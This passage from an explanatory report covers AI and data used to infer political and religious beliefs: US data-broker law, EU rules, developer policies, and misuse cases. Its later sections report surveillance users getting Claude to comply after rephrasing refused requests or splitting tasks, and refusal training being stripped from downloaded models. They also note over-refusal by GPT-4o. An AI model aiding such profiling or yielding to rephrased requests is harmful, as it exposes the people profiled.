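Ordinary location data take a little more work to use because they usually identify a phone by a number instead of its owner's name. But the place where the phone spends its nights reveals the owner's home address. Someone could then infer that a person whose phone is at a mosque every Friday is Muslim, or that a person who attends several rallies for one cause supports it. These inferences can be wrong, since the person may be the mosque's caretaker or a journalist covering the rallies.

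Other purchases are broader. Just Security cites reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives location data on phones inside the United States. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories.

In July 2026, the news site 404 Media published a leaked internal list of ICE's analytical tools, which Cushing summarises in *surveillance state*, a page of posts on the site Techdirt. The list includes smartphone location data, facial recognition, social media monitoring, number plate records, insurance claims and consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. It apparently dates from 2024, so it omits ImmigrationOS, and the agency may have dropped some of the tools. The list is evidence of what staff could look up, but not of how often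 they did so or whether they were looking for political views.

### From records to guesses about belief

Older software could combine such records only by matching details, such as a name or phone number, that appeared in two databases. A language model can extract facts directly from posts, transcripts and reports, and guess at what they leave out. Just Security cites studies in which models linked anonymous accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles.

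An analyst could also ask a model to list everyone who has a given trait. Just Security's examples include asking who holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. As tests on online posts have shown, a model would answer such questions fairly well for people who write openly about politics and much less well for everyone else. It might give both sets of answers with equal confidence. In one study that Just Security cites, five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. An analyst who expects to be blamed more for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one has little reason to question the model's answer.

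No public document appears to show an American agency using a language model to infer political or religious beliefs from purchased records, although this is technically possible and there is evidence of interest. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including location and browsing records, a demand that contributed to its dispute with the company. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, is testing an assistant that uses a person's face to search the web for their employers, associates and accounts. According to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the company has not released the assistant to police and says that people would have to verify its findings.

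Critics fear that AI will remove a practical limit on political surveillance, the number of people needed to do it. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A few analysts with a language model could now compile far more. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony to Congress, warns that AI drastically increases what intelligence agencies can do with the data they already hold.

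### What the law allows

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to conduct a search. Courts long held that this protection did not cover records people had given a company, such as a bank or phone provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, ruling that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Court extended this reasoning to much shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

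Both cases were about compelling a company to hand over records. The government argues that buying records compels nobody, so it needs no warrant. Critics answer that a visit to a rally is just as private if an agency learns of it from a broker. The critics' argument fits the Court's concern about what location records reveal, but the Court has not applied either ruling to purchases.

EPIC's *Join Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information* explains that the Stored Communications Act restricts phone companies, messaging services and social media platforms from voluntarily giving users' data to the government. The act does not cover data brokers or many app developers, so an agency can buy data from a broker even when a phone company could not lawfully volunteer the same data.

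Internal rules add little. A 2024 framework for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but does not say that location data are sensitive and leaves each agency to decide. Two presidential memoranda have since changed the setting in which agencies use such data:

- National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, of September 2025, is about domestic terrorism and political violence. It names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among its concerns and calls for investigations of organisations and their funders. Critics fear that this lets agencies treat lawful opposition as a security threat.
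- National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 2026, replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. It requires that the use of AI respect civil liberties and privacy law, but does not explain how. A more detailed framework was due in September 2026.

Congress has considered stricter rules for years. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it with bipartisan support in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a similar bill with bipartisan sponsors, was still pending in the summer of 2026. In March of that year, the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) urged Congress to close what it called the "data broker loophole". Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and any bill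 that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

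## European Union law on inferred beliefs

The European Union regulates the inference of people's beliefs mainly through two laws, whereas American law places few limits on buying records that reveal them. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's politics, religion and certain other traits from biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the use of data that reveal such traits, which can include names, posts and purchases. The AI Act's ban is stricter than the GDPR's restrictions, but it covers very few of the methods that researchers and companies have used.

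### The ban and its conditions

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. It bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals in order to infer their politics, their religion or philosophy, their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list five conditions, all of which must hold:

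1. Someone sells or supplies the AI system in the EU, puts it into service there, or uses it.
2. Its purpose is to assign people to categories on the basis of biometric data.
3. It categorises individuals, not just a group as a whole.
4. It uses those individuals' own biometric data.
5. It aims to infer one of the listed traits.

Software extracts biometric data from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. The European Commission excludes clothes, accessories such as scarves and crosses, and social media activity from this category.

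The Commission's examples of banned systems include a program that guesses social media users' politics from the faces in their photos in order to send them political messages, and one that guesses their sexual orientation in the same way in order to show them advertisements. The Commission also mentions systems that claim to infer race from a voice, or religion from tattoos or faces. The ban therefore depends on a system's purpose rather than its accuracy, and can cover a classifier that is only slightly more accurate than chance.

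The distinction between bodies and accessories has some odd results. A tattoo of a cross can count as biometric data, but a cross on a necklace does not. Dawei Wang's program could predict sexual orientation from images that showed only a thin border around the hidden face. A system that used only such borders might fall outside the ban, since its input would contain little or none of the person's body.

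Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but its guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### Exceptions

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are a technically necessary part of another commercial service. The Commission's examples are filters that show shoppers how a product would look on them or let social media users alter their pictures. Political advertising doesn't qualify for this exclusion, because a platform can show adverts without analysing anyone's face.

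The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers may label faces to check that their training data represent all ethnic groups. Police may sort suspected child abuse images by features such as age, scars and eye colour to help identify victims.

Article 5(1)(g) is unclear about law enforcement. After the exception for datasets, it adds "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read alone, could let police categorise anyone's face for any listed trait. The Commission treats these words as part of the exception for lawfully acquired datasets. The act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 30*, supports this by giving hair and eye colour as examples. The Commission's reading is more sensible, because the other would let police do much of what the ban seems intended to prevent. But the Court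 has not ruled on it, and Denmark may opt out of the ban where it concerns the police.

The AI Act does not apply to systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, so it would not have stopped Kosinski's experiments or the Danish study of candidates' faces. It also excludes testing before a product goes on sale, but not tests on people in real conditions. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are excluded too, even if a private company operates them. A police force that used a "Uyghur alert" in Europe would have to comply with the act, but an intelligence agency might not.

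### Four systems

The following table applies the ban to four systems like those in earlier experiments, assuming that a company sells them in the EU.

| System | What it uses | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Politics classifier for photographs | Face descriptors | Yes |
| Religion classifier for names | Spelling of names | No |
| Language model that guesses politics | Written posts | No |
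| Voter score | Age, address, purchases | No |

The first system meets all five conditions. The other three do not, because a name, a post and an address are not bodily characteristics. In discussing the AI Act's separate ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, the Commission explains that a program that infers emotions from written text does not use biometric data, while one that analyses how a person types does. The same definition applies here, so a program may infer someone's politics from the words of a comment without breaking the ban, but not from the rhythm of the keystrokes.

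Many current models handle both text and pictures, which makes the distinction harder to apply. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested guessed some X users' politics from only a name and a picture. A company that used a model this way could break the ban if the guess depended on the face. The Commission expects developers of general-purpose models to forbid banned uses in their terms and to act when they learn of misuse.

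### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs and several other traits, unless an exception applies. Exceptions apply when people give explicit consent, when they have clearly made the information public themselves, or when parties and churches keep records on their own members. EU or national law can also allow processing for research or for a substantial public interest.

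In Case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice interpreted "revealing" to cover data from which someone can work out a belief, as well as data that state it outright. The head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of interests, part of which the authorities would publish online. The declaration had to name his spouse or partner. Because a reader can often deduce sexual orientation from a partner's name, the Court held that publishing such information counts as processing sensitive data.

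A year later the Court applied the same idea to browsing records in Case C-252/21, which concerned data that Meta collected about its users from other websites and apps. The Court held that processing is covered if it allows sensitive information to be revealed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A record of visits to a political party's website or a gay dating site could reveal such information.

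On this interpretation, Article 9 applies to all four systems in the table. Austria's Supreme Court had already reached the same conclusion about Austrian Post's party labels. A company would need explicit consent or another exception to assign such labels.

The exception for public information is narrow. It covers a person who writes "I am a Catholic" on an open profile, but probably not someone whose posts only suggest it. In 2024 the Court held that a man's public remark about being gay did not entitle Meta to gather other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

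Under the wide interpretation, an ordinary staff list might be sensitive data if names can reveal religion, even when no one has tried to infer religion from it. The Court could avoid this result by protecting such a list only when someone uses it to infer religion, but it said in the Meta case that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. It is therefore hard to see where the limit lies.

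The GDPR does not cover police work or national security. A separate directive on policing forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as religion or political opinion.

### Is a wrong guess sensitive data?

The Court held in the Meta case that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct. It can therefore cover a false inference, such as when a program labels a Hindu woman as Muslim because of her husband's name. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, about orders from an online pharmacy, the Court held that a customer's order can be health data even if the medicine is only probably for that customer.

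It is better to protect wrong guesses as well as correct ones. A company seldom knows which of its guesses are wrong, so it could not otherwise tell which of its labels the law protected. In a search for members of a small group, most of the people flagged do not belong to it. Excluding wrong guesses would leave these people unprotected, even though officials might treat them all as members.

The Court has not set a threshold for how strong a guess must be to count as revealing a person's beliefs. A label such as "high affinity" for a party attributes an opinion to someone, even if most people with that label vote for another party. But a score that gives a voter a 50% chance of supporting one of two parties attributes almost no opinion to them.

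Someone whose beliefs a company has labeled incorrectly can demand a correction, but correcting a religious label may mean disclosing their actual religion. Asking the company to delete the label avoids this.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. A leaked early draft would have reversed C-184/20. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, Article 9 would have protected only data that directly reveal a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have remained protected, but a pattern of visits to political websites would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that infers an employee's illness from the location of a work phone and records it for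 use in promotion decisions.

The Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, was "quite relieved".

The part of the package that amends the AI Act became law on 27 July 2026 and left the ban on biometric categorisation in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended act, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the new bans concern sexual deepfakes and similar material. The amendment also delayed the act's rules for many "high-risk" systems by 16 months. These include biometric systems that sort people by sensitive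 traits but fall outside the ban, so the delay weakens the act's protection against them.

The GDPR part is still a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the proposal would let companies develop and run AI using personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Sensitive data, however, could be in a training set only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep them out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

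The privacy group noyb objects that companies could do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the safeguards that the member states added only repeat existing duties. The first objection seems overstated for inferred beliefs, because an exception for incidental data would not cover a company that deliberately collected data to predict religion. But the exception would be hard to apply. If every text that hints at the writer's politics counts as sensitive, a company could hardly find and delete all such texts from the billions used to train a language model.

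*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The three institutions must then agree on a text, so any of this could still change.

### Enforcement

It is unclear whether any authority has yet enforced the ban on biometric categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum cites no fine or order under it and relies on the Commission's hypothetical examples. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also gives a hypothetical example in *Prohibited practices*, of a platform that sorts users by sexual orientation.

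National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Few people would know they had reason to complain, since a platform can analyse their photographs without telling them. But the GDPR entitles people to ask a company what data it holds on them, which is how the Austrian lawyer discovered his supposed affinity for the Freedom Party.

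### Too narrow, or too broad?

In 2021, European privacy regulators called for a much wider ban, covering automated recognition of faces, voices, gait and other human features in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that developers might design systems that achieve much the same result as banned ones without ever naming a banned trait. A camera that detects headscarves and crosses, for instance, would fall outside the ban as the Commission interprets it, although either is usually far better evidence of religion than the shape of a face.

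The ban also covers face analysis, one of the less accurate methods. A campaign that had to give it up would lose very little, because the accounts that Americans followed on Twitter revealed their politics much more reliably than faces did, and names identified nearly all the Muslims in an Indian survey.

Defenders can argue that faces need stricter protection because people can stop posting but can't avoid showing their faces in public, and that other rules cover some of the gap. The AI Act also bans certain forms of social scoring and predicting, solely from profiling, that someone will commit a crime. The GDPR covers names and posts, but it regulates the use of personal data rather than the sale of software. A company could therefore apparently sell software that infers religion from names, even if most of its European customers had no lawful way to use it.

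The main argument that the ban goes too far concerns consent. An adult who wants an app to guess their politics from a selfie can consent to this under the GDPR, but the AI Act has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict between the two laws and wants further guidance. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because consent lifts the GDPR's prohibition but doesn't create a right to offer the service. A university that put such an app online to warn the public might still be unsure whether the app counted as research.

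There are exceptions for research and bias checks, and it is hard to think of a valuable service that needs to guess a person's religion or politics from their face. Employers checking whether a hiring program disadvantages Muslims can ask applicants for their religion, with their consent. The Commission's 2025 proposal would also add an article to the AI Act permitting the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*.

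## What AI developers forbid and what their models refuse

The EU's ban on inferring beliefs from people's bodies applies only to systems sold, supplied or used in the EU. AI developers' own rules apply to customers in other countries too, and some of them cover text as well as faces. But the rules are hard to enforce against anyone who doesn't use the developer's service, such as a police force that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

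### Four sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have the broadest rule. They forbid customers to classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. The rule appears to cover a program that guesses people's religion from their names or their politics from their comments, because it isn't limited to faces. For customers in the EU, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* also lists the act's ban on inferring such traits from biometric data.

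Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is narrower on inference but more detailed on surveillance. It bans inferring politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, in nearly the same words as the AI Act, but has no general ban on inferring them from text. It forbids certain uses, such as tracking people's online activities or associations without their consent, compiling dossiers to intimidate or surveil someone, and building tools for these purposes. It exempts content moderation, journalism and aggregated analysis. A customer who had Claude guess the politics of 1,000 commenters so that police could watch them would therefore break the policy, but a researcher who did the same to measure the forum's overall political leaning probably would not.

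The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent". It does not specifically mention inferring someone's beliefs. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, a family of models that anyone can download, forbid inferring sensitive personal information without legally required consent. Rules that depend on local law protect people least when the state does the screening, because the state can write the law to allow it.

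OpenAI forbids using its services for political campaigning, while Anthropic has dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Both companies can make exceptions for governments. Any use for national security, policing or intelligence needs OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic may agree different limits with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate.

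These policies apply to customers but not to the developers themselves. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what users discuss with its chatbot.

### Training a model to decline

After a model's main training, developers train it further on sample requests, rewarding refusals to some and helpful answers to others. In 2024 OpenAI described how it had done this for guesses about people's traits, in the system card (a safety report) for GPT-4o, which could listen to speech. It distinguished two kinds of guess about a speaker:

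- "Ungrounded inference" is a guess that the audio alone cannot support, for instance about religion, politics or sexual preference.
- "Sensitive trait attribution" is a guess that the audio could plausibly support, for instance about accent or nationality.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse the first kind of request and answer the second cautiously, for example by saying that someone sounds British. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. Needless refusals also count as errors, so a model that refused everything would score 50% if the test questions were split evenly between the two kinds.

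The distinction between grounded and ungrounded guesses works better for voices than for text. A model should refuse to guess someone's religion from a recording of them ordering a pizza, because the recording contains almost no evidence of it. But a hundred Reddit comments may contain plenty of evidence for a grounded guess, which is more dangerous to the writer because it is more likely to be right.

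Models have refused inconsistently in experiments. Later versions of GPT-4o refused too often to be useful for Cerina's election forecasts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted members of Congress by party from pictures of their faces, which Anthropic's current policy appears to forbid.

### The same skill in useful work

Models that refused every inference about politics or religion from text would be worse at many legitimate tasks. A translator has to know that "Taiwan authorities" and "Taiwan government" imply different views of the island's status. A moderator has to tell whether someone who calls Falun Gong an "evil cult" is attacking its followers or quoting a Chinese official. Researchers who want to know whether a welfare office shortchanges Muslims may have to infer religion from names.

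Ordinary assistance also relies on inference. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the model can infer something about her health, her job and her relationship with her manager. Getting the tone right requires some of these inferences. Most participants in the study were uncomfortable with at least one inference about themselves, but some who accepted an inference as accurate wanted only to limit who else could use it.

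A single request often does not show how the answer will be used. A political scientist, a moderator and an intelligence contractor could all ask a model to sort 25 posts by political leaning. Developers therefore also look for suspicious patterns in how an account uses the model over time.

### Accounts that developers caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an intelligence contractor's account, apparently linked to the commercial surveillance vendor S2T. The contractor gave Claude posts by people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, about 25 at a time, and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, when the project was still a pilot.

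The report describes several other surveillance operations, and Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. Its safeguards had often failed before then:

| User | What they used Claude for | How the safeguards performed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese operation targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling people from over 100 WhatsApp groups, and recruiting informants | Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and mass fake personas, but helped with much of the rest |
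| Chinese police academy student | Naming ten citizens for "control", such as coercive questioning | Claude refused a first request, then complied after the user rephrased it |
| Two Iranian security units | Analysing 155,216 tweets, and building surveillance software | Claude refused explicit profiling requests, but not many of the software requests |
| Consultant in Mali | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models |

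In many of these cases, the users already knew their targets' affiliation. A Chinese religious affairs office compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, whose religion is public knowledge, and on Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. Claude mainly translated, summarised and formatted material. According to Anthropic, this let one office produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. The S2T account and one of the Iranian units did use Claude to infer political views from posts, but the report gives no accuracy figures for those labels.

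In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed that Chinese security services received the tool's reports on protests in the West. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

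These reports cover only the operations that the companies found and chose to describe, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its enforcement as effective, but it admits in its report that in one case Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new policy draws on these cases.

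Looking for accounts used for surveillance is also a search for a rare trait in a large population. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to surveillance operations, and a monitoring program flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 accounts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. A developer can have staff investigate every flagged account, but banning them all automatically would mostly affect innocent customers, perhaps including researchers who study repression.

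### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can close the accounts of such secret customers when it discovers them, but it has to negotiate limits in advance with an open customer such as the American military. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed some of its rules for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

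Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. The Intercept (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered the government to phase out the company's tools within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

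The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the contract needed no extra restriction because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. As Just Security points out, the Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass surveillance. It could therefore use a model to search purchased records for people's political views without violating the ban as it understands it.

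There is a reasonable case that elected officials and courts, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. But this argument is weaker where the law does not yet cover what the technology can do, and it does not justify forcing a company to sell a service for a purpose it objects to. The Pentagon could have bought a different model. Instead, it declared Anthropic a security risk, which also kept defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

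OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. After protests from users and employees, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first version was "opportunistic and sloppy". According to EFF, he published added wording that said the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". EFF objected that the reference to existing law could allow surveillance that the government considers legal. The word "intentionally" may also allow the system to be used in foreign intelligence programmes that collect Americans' messages incidentally.

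Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI official said the contract excludes work under Title 50, the part of American law that covers most activities of the CIA and the National Security Agency. That would remove one of critics' main concerns. OpenAI has since published principles that rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance, and says they apply to its existing military work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

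Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. On that reasoning, a developer's ability to train refusals into a model can count as a security risk.

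On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

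### Models that run on someone else's computer

All of these controls are weaker when people can download the model. The developer cannot see what they ask it or close their accounts, and anyone with the files can remove its refusal training by training it further. The licence still applies, but the developer would have to discover a violation and then enforce the terms against the violator, which might be a foreign intelligence service.

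Small models are good enough for some of this work, as Llama-3.1-8B's pooled guesses about Reddit users' politics showed. The social media monitoring tool that OpenAI reported in February 2025 seems to have run at least partly on a version of Llama. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some users had switched to open models after the company's safeguards or enforcement hindered them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

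Controls on hosted models can still slow people down. The Malian consultant used Claude to write software, not to read dossiers, and would probably have worked more slowly without it. A ban months earlier might have delayed the system, but closing the account made no difference once the system was running on local models. Such delays matter most to people with little money or technical skill, such as a small vendor or an employer curious about the staff's politics, whereas a state can hire engineers and buy its own computers.

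Refusal training can stop a casual user who asks outright whether a neighbour is gay, but it is weak against someone who splits the job into harmless-looking requests. Account monitoring helps in that case because the requests may form a pattern. Contracts can cover uses that neither would catch, but only if the customer accepts the terms and both sides define "surveillance" the same way.

### Whether to publish

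Researchers can also limit misuse by not publishing methods for inferring people's beliefs. Kosinski has defended publishing them, arguing that companies and governments could already use the same tools and that people cannot protect themselves from a threat they have not heard of.

Andrews and colleagues reply that such papers can cause harm even if the classifiers don't work as claimed, because they give scientific credibility to the idea that faces reveal character. The way researchers report their results can make this worse. A company selling a gay-detection program could quote Kosinski and Wang's "accuracy of 91%" without mentioning that the figure was an AUC.

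That argument supports careful reporting more than silence. A paper would still warn the public if it also stated how many of the people flagged in a realistic population would be misclassified, and it would be much less useful as an advertisement.

Withholding material can also make it harder to settle whether a study's results were right, as happened when Wang and Kosinski added noise to the data they published.

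Keeping a method secret also protects people less than it did in 2018. Wang and Kosinski needed thousands of labelled photographs and some statistical skill, while guessing a stranger's politics from their posts now takes only a short prompt and a free model. Researchers can still give people some protection by withholding trained face classifiers and lists of people labelled by religion or orientation, because others could use these immediately.
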